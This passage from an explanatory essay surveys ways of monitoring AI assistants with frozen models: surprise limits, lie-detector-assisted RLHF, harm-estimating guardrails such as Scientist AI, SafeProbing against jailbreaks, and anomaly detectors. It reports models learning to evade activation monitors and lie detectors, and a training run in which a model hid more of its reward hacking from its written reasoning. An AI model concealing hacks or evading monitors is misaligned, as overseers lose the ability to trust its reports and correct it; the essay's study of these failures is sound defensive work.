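With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can always do something that the base model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was farther from real teachers than from the model that imitates them, as their argument predicts.

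The silent teacher is a bad result but not a catastrophic one, and the experiment did not test the theory's claim that behaviour is simple because it maximises reward, since silence is simple whether or not it does. Still, the result is fairly strong evidence against relying on a surprise limit after optimisation. Average surprisal is KL divergence plus entropy, and an agent that nearly always stays silent has very little entropy, so a surprise monitor would probably rate its lines as more normal than an ordinary teacher's.

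### A more cautious reference model

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the frozen model. Their "pessimistic" imitator keeps the most plausible explanations of how people act and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns, rather than an average. Suppose three plausible explanations give a routine action probabilities of 90%, 95% and 99%, and give deleting the file 2%, 1% and 0%. The imitator gives the routine action 90% and the deletion zero. The probabilities now add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

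If the true explanation is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people it imitates would. An assistant's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least its KL divergence from those people, so an upper limit on the first also limits the second. The imitator's requests for help become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

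Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic system. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models may be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might leave out the explanation that matters. The approach also needs people available to help, and it may prevent an AI system from doing useful things that no person would have thought of.

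### Detectors as training signals

Developers could also train an assistant to avoid whatever a detector flags. There is little direct evidence on how this would affect a surprise score, but researchers have studied this kind of training with other detectors.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used a lie detector during RLHF. The detector is a small classifier applied to the internal activations of the original, frozen model. Unlike a surprise score, it needs labelled lies. In one scenario, an assistant helps an activist plan a protest and knows that her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. When asked how the preparations are going, a truthful assistant mentions the leak, while a deceptive one only praises the plans.

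The detector affected only how replies were labelled. If it flagged a reply, a simulated expert judged it. Otherwise, a simulated cheap labeller did, and preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. These labels trained a reward model, which trained the assistant with a limit on KL divergence from its starting point.

When the detector caught 99% of lies during labelling, the final share of undetected deceptive replies was 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. For the larger models, undetected deception was lower than before reinforcement learning, so the method helped. A version that gave every flagged reply a bad score without consulting an expert did about as well.

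However, these final figures come from a detector threshold meant to catch 99.9% of lies. If 14% of all replies were lies that the detector missed, it caught at most 86% of the trained model's lies. This doesn't prove that the model learned to evade the detector, since undetected deception was already common before that stage. But a developer who relied on the recall measured on prepared examples would have greatly overestimated the share of the model's lies that the detector caught.

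False alarms also rose sharply when the detector's training data differed from the replies it judged. A detector trained on a different dataset and set to catch 90% of lies flagged more than 30% of the Qwen models' truthful replies. In another test, a detector trained on text by other models flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful replies at high recall.

Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the detector out of the reward because models in earlier experiments had learned to avoid detection. Models learned to evade monitors of their internal activity when training directly rewarded low scores, and a model penalised for plans to cheat in its written reasoning learned to hide them. A strong enough KL penalty, or a suitable weight on the detector's penalty, could prevent models from evading lie detectors. A KL penalty may therefore help keep another detector meaningful,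 but it isn't a reliable safeguard alone.

A penalty can affect what a model admits more than what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

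If these measures cover the same hacks, 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. A developer who watched only the reasoning would have seen hacks fall from 89 to 80 and thought the model was improving.

An assistant can lower its detector score either by behaving better or by changing whatever else the detector responds to. A surprise score is a particularly poor training signal because it depends heavily on wording. In the earlier experiment with tweets, a small amount of fine-tuning on human writing changed the scores drastically, even though the training was not designed to affect the detector.

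### Keeping the score for audits

It is safer to leave the score out of training and apply it only to finished models or to replies in deployment. Training then does not reward the assistant for low scores, and the developer's measured error rates are more likely to stay accurate.

Audits still involve some selection, but the capped-ratio argument limits its effect. Suppose one training run in 1,000 produces a model that misbehaves without raising its audit score. If a developer does ten independent runs and releases the model with the lowest score, the chance of releasing such a model is at most 1 in 100. Training against the score has no such limit, since it adjusts the model thousands of times in whatever direction lowers the score. The limit for audits also disappears if the developer keeps retraining one model until the audit stops flagging it, because this amounts to slowly training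 against the score.

The drawback is that developers lose an easy way to suppress behaviour they know about. Hollinsworth and colleagues' method is a reasonable compromise where experts can judge the flagged replies, because experts are harder to satisfy with a change of wording. In a similar audit, auditors would investigate surprising replies, and any later training would address the cause they found.

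A frozen model may also have been used in training for a purpose other than detection. If it was the reference for the KL penalty, the assistant has already learned to produce outputs with low surprise under that model. An auditor should therefore choose a frozen model that was not used in training. Even then, the model is only partly independent, since the earlier image models ranked pictures almost identically despite being trained on quite different collections, and language models trained on the same web text may have much the same blind spots.

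## Asking a frozen model about harm

All the scores so far depend on how probable an output is in its context, p(output | context). A frozen model could instead estimate how probable harm is if the output is allowed, p(harm | context, output).

Suppose an agent has to free disk space on a server and proposes deleting a folder called "old_backups". An earlier error message shows that the main database is corrupted, so the folder probably holds the only good copy. The table compares this proposal with a safer one, using invented figures.

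| Proposed action | Surprisal | Chance of losing data |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "old_backups" | 4 bits | 90% |
| Move the folder to spare storage under a random 12-character name | 80 bits | 0.1% |

A surprise limit of 50 bits would stop the safe action and allow the dangerous one, while a 5% limit on the chance of harm would stop only the dangerous one.

Estimating harm doesn't require assumption 1, so it could in principle catch a false "Done", however ordinary the word is. But the model has to predict consequences, and somebody has to define harm.

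The simplest way to estimate the chance that an action will lose data is to ask a pretrained language model whether it will, and read off the probability of "yes". This is the probability that text like this continues with "yes", not the probability that data will be lost. If most people who write about old backups consider them safe to delete, a good predictor of text will assign a higher probability to "no".

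### Predicting facts instead of text

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025 to avoid this problem. It is designed to make honest predictions and have no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that the research organisation LawZero is pursuing. The central part of that version, the Predictor, takes a statement in plain language and returns the probability that it is true, given other statements.

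The training data would first go through a step called contextualization, which separates facts from claims. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards becomes a record that the claim appeared in its FAQ in 2025. The Predictor has to work out separately how probable it is that the Earth does so. During training, the possible explanations for somebody claiming X must include "X is true", along with others such as error or deceit.

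In the to-do list example, the record would be that the assistant told the user the task was on the list. A developer could then ask the frozen model for the probability that the task *is* on the list, which should be low after an error message.

The Predictor is "disinterested" in the sense that it is trained on a fixed dataset and never rewarded for what happens after people act on its answers. Such rewards might teach it to distort its estimates of harm to bring about the rewarded outcomes.

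Before releasing an answer or allowing an action, a guardrail asks the Predictor for the odds of harm with and without it, and computes

excess = ln(odds of harm if it goes ahead) − ln(odds of harm if withheld)

The guardrail withholds the answer if the excess is above a set limit. A limit of 2.3 allows roughly a tenfold increase in the odds of harm. If the chance of harm rises from 0.1% to 2%, the excess is about 3.0, so the guardrail would block the answer. If the chance stays at 50%, the excess is zero and the answer passes. A rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 gives an excess of 4.6, so the guardrail would block that answer too, although the final risk is 200 times smaller than in the first example.

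The Predictor could itself be dangerous if it systematically underestimated harm. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces such a Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The bound has the same form as the capped ratio in the previous section, but it applies to whole models instead of single replies.

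The mathematics is simple, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates, and that C is small because nothing in training favours those underestimates. These are plausibility arguments, and nobody has measured either number for a real system. The bound also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

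### The worst plausible theory

A single estimate of harm can hide disagreement between theories that fit the data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The average of their estimates could be far too low if the member who is right is in the minority, but the highest estimate can't be lower than the right one.

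The method considers only theories that are plausible enough. Suppose the agent proposes to delete the backup folder, and three theories about other copies pass this test (the figures are again invented).

| Theory | Plausibility given the data | Chance of losing data |
|---|---|---|
| Another server has a full copy | 90% | 0.1% |
| Another server has most of it | 8% | 5% |
| There is no other copy | 2% | 60% |

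The weighted average is 1.7%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the deletion. The cautious method ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose plausibility is at least α times the combined plausibility of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three theories, uses the worst estimate, 60%, and blocks the deletion. With α = 0.05, it drops the third theory, and the worst remaining estimate is 5%.

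This resembles the pessimistic imitator in the previous section, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation assigns. Here the guarantee is that the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

If there are initially 1,024 equally likely theories and the developer wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.00005. The method then keeps some very unlikely theories, and one alarming theory among them is enough to block an action.

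Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated slot machine with ten arms and 1,024 possible theories about how they pay. The machine explodes if a payout is too high, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. With a very small α, the only range where the guarantee was available, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

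Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk of explosion per action. If every action carried that much risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions would be 93%. The limit per action therefore has to be much lower than the total risk a developer will accept.

### Whether the estimates could be trusted

Scientist AI was still a design as of the 2026 paper, which gives requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm. The Predictor would not start from a pretrained language model, so a developer can't simply use an existing frozen model. Bengio and colleagues do suggest fine-tuning a pretrained model on contextualized data as an experiment. The cautious oracle existed as mathematics and the slot-machine simulation.

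Either works only if its probabilities are right in situations nobody has seen. The safety bound for Scientist AI is relative to what can be inferred from the data. If the data contain nothing about a hazard, an honest Predictor can give it a low probability, and the guardrail will let it through. The probabilities of rare harms are also hard to check. A developer would have to follow up 100,000 outputs to see about ten cases of a harm that should occur once in 10,000.

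Surprise may be useful here in the way Bishop originally intended, as a reason to distrust the estimate of harm and ask a person instead.

Harm is also hard to define. Some harms are easy to state, such as "the user believes the task is saved and it is not", but a developer who uses a list of such narrow harms has much less hope of catching unforeseen failures. "The user is worse off" covers far more, but people disagree about what it means. Both designs allow for several interpretations of a definition, so a guardrail can be cautious about the worst of them. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they argue that a guardrail can be useful without one.

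Computation may be the largest obstacle. A program can go through 1,024 theories, but not every theory that can be written in English or code. The usual approach is to train a neural network to approximate the result. According to the 2024 paper, finding the cautious set of theories is much harder than approximating their probabilities. The paper also lists an open problem, the same issue as in assumption 4, of how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the network's estimates.

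### Surprise at a verdict

Zhao, Wang and colleagues introduced SafeProbing in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (January 2026). They had noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a disclaimer after complying, so their method appends "Note that this is" to a partly written reply and measures the model's surprisal on the continuation "illegal and unethical". The surprisal is high after a harmless reply, where the phrase is out of place, and low after a harmful one, so the method flags *low* surprisal.

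The score always covers the same three words, so the reply's length, names and style affect it only indirectly. This avoids many problems with scoring the reply itself. The usual threshold is an average of 2.0 nats per token, or about 2.9 bits.

The check has to run while the model is writing. In one example, where a jailbroken model wrote a guide to identity theft, the score was 4.37 nats after the introduction, fell to 0.07 in the middle of the instructions, and rose to 5.29 after a closing paragraph about protecting people from such crimes. A check only at the end would have passed the guide. SafeProbing therefore checks at a random 20% of tokens and stops the reply if any score is below the threshold.

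The table shows the share of harmful prompts that got a safe reply, averaged over three kinds of jailbreak, for small models from Qwen and Mistral. A separate guard model judged the replies.

| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 10.5% |
| Model judges its own finished reply | 66.5% | 91.0% |
| SafeProbing, original model | 90.3% | 87.4% |
| SafeProbing, fine-tuned model | 93.1% | 97.8% |

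The third row is the most relevant because it uses the model's likelihoods with no extra training. These likelihoods contain a strong signal about harm, although on Mistral, having the model judge its reply worked slightly better. For the last row, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each model on about 900 labelled replies. They also tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about stealing a car in a video game. The original Qwen wrongly refused 23 of these prompts and the fine-tuned copy refused 18. For Mistral, the number fell from 17 to 11.

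When the fine-tuned version checked only the finished reply, its average fell from 93.1% to 41.1% on Qwen and from 97.8% to 84.5% on Mistral. Checking 20% of tokens made replies take 48% longer. Checking 5% reduced the added time to 12%, with only a small loss in detection.

The score depends heavily on the exact wording of the verdict. During one kind of attack on Qwen, the median score was 0.35 nats for "illegal and unethical", 2.15 for "against the law" and 4.41 for "not allowed and harmful". At the usual threshold, a detector using the second phrase would have missed more than half of these attacks, and one using the third would have missed more than 90%. A developer has to choose a phrase the model is likely to use and set the threshold for that phrase.

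Results also varied between models. Against a jailbreak called DRA, the version without fine-tuning protected Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and GLM-4 on only 48% to 55% of prompts from a second collection, compared with 8% to 18% with no defence.

These tests all used jailbreaks, where the reply is openly harmful. A false report of success is neither illegal nor obviously unethical. A follow-up such as "Note that this is false" might work, but only if the conversation contains evidence, such as the error message, that would lead the model to assign "false" a higher probability.

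### The reasons behind an output

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC proposed in 2022, examines the reasons behind an output. In ARC's example of a diamond in a vault, the predicted picture normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same diamond. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the predicted picture stays the same for a different reason.

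The method would first find an explanation, in terms of the model's internal workings, of why it predicts an undisturbed diamond in a trusted set of cases. For a new case, it would test whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. It would flag unusual processing, which can occur even on an ordinary input, whereas a standard anomaly detector flags unusual inputs or outputs.

The trusted set might contain a little undetected tampering, so ARC suggests flagging a new case if the diamond appears safe for a reason that isn't needed to explain nearly all the trusted cases. Suppose the diamond appears safe in 97% of trusted cases because nobody tried to steal it, in 2.9% because guards stopped a thief, and in 0.1% for an unidentified reason. If up to 0.5% of trusted cases might involve tampering, the good reasons need to cover at least 99.5%. The first two reasons cover 99.9%,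 so the rule would flag a new case that depends on the unidentified one. It would pass a case that depends on the guards, because the other two reasons cover only 97.1%.

This rule would also flag a clever new defence that never occurred in the trusted set. ARC describes possible ways around this, such as checking whether a camera and a pressure plate agree because the diamond is really there. A more basic problem is that ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" of a neural network's behaviour, and thought it quite possible that nobody could find such explanations for large models.

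The cautious oracle has a version of the same problem. A theory that predicts harm and one that predicts *recorded* harm fit the data equally well as long as the recording works. The oracle keeps both theories and acts on the higher estimate of harm, which could prevent the first act of tampering if tampering counts as harmful under the theory of real harm.

### Tests on "quirky" models

Researchers have tested simpler detectors that look for unusual internal activity without trying to explain it. EleutherAI, a research group, trained language models to answer questions accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to use an unreliable shortcut when it began with "Bob:". The detector learned what was normal from easy questions with the Alice prefix, then had to pick out those with the Bob prefix among harder questions. In the first study, from December 2023, the detector had an average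 AUROC of 0.95.

That test was too easy because a detector could succeed using the name alone. EleutherAI made a harder version with many names for each character, and used different names for fitting and testing. The best detector that scored each case as it arrived averaged 0.87. One that also used the whole unlabelled test set averaged 0.94, but this is closer to auditing outputs later than to monitoring them live.

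Johnston and colleagues extended the harder version to a second model in 2025. The table gives AUROC on four tasks, averaged over detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Adding numbers | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection was good on arithmetic but no better than guessing on some other tasks. On city populations, the same methods worked well on one model and failed on the other, although both models had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently.

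Bob's shortcut often gives the right answer, so Alice and Bob give identical answers to some questions. A score based on the answer alone couldn't distinguish them on these questions, but Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations did, with an AUROC of 0.83. Its AUROC was 0.79 on questions where the answers differed. However, the shortcuts and their triggers were simple, and the tests didn't involve deliberate concealment.

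### Distances in larger frozen models

A separate frozen model can also supply the activations. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, May 2026) tests whether detection improves as the frozen model grows. It computes Mahalanobis distances from the model's activations, using only unlabelled familiar data as the reference. The image models were three sizes of DINOv3, and the language models were Qwen3 at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The table gives AUROC.

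| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 | two sets of similar images (average) | 0.707 | 0.797 | 0.887 |
| CLINC150 requests | requests of other kinds | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.903 |
| SST film reviews | other text | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.951 |

The improvement is largest on the hard pairs. The earlier single-image typicality test scored 0.548 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, so this is a big advance on pixel likelihoods. The choice of detector also mattered less in larger models. Barkley and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with a small diffusion model that tests typicality in the same activations. On the ImageNet-200 tests, the average gap between their scores shrank from 0.093 with the smallest DINOv3 to 0.005 with the largest.

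This is good evidence for a weaker form of assumption 2, that a frozen model can recognise unfamiliar data if the developer reads its activations and shows it examples of what counts as familiar. It is not evidence that misbehaviour is unfamiliar, because all the tests used unfamiliar *inputs*, and in MOOD, distances in an untouched pretrained model added at most about one point of recall to a guard model.

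### What each method needs

| Method | Examples or definitions | Access to the watched system | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average surprise | good outputs, to set the limit | its outputs and their context | one pass through a frozen model |
| Estimated chance of harm | a definition of harm and data that bear on it | its proposed actions and their context | no practical method yet for realistic theories |
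| Surprise at a verdict | a well-chosen phrase and a threshold; labels for the fine-tuned version | its replies as it writes them | replies take 12% to 48% longer |
| Unusual activity in the watched model | trusted examples of normal behaviour | its internal activations | small once fitted |
| Distance in a separate frozen model | unlabelled familiar data | its outputs and their context | one pass, plus a small calculation |

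A company that buys access to another company's assistant usually can't see the assistant's activations, so it can't use the fourth method. It can still run the assistant's replies through its own frozen model, but that model's activations depend on how it processes the finished text and can't show why the assistant wrote it. Two identical replies in identical conversations will therefore get the same score, even if the assistant was honest in one and deceptive in the other.

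The methods that need no labels all need someone to confirm which behaviour is normal, and false reports that nobody caught can end up among the trusted examples. A definition of harm avoids this particular problem, because a model that predicts consequences could flag an output as harmful even if it occurs every day.
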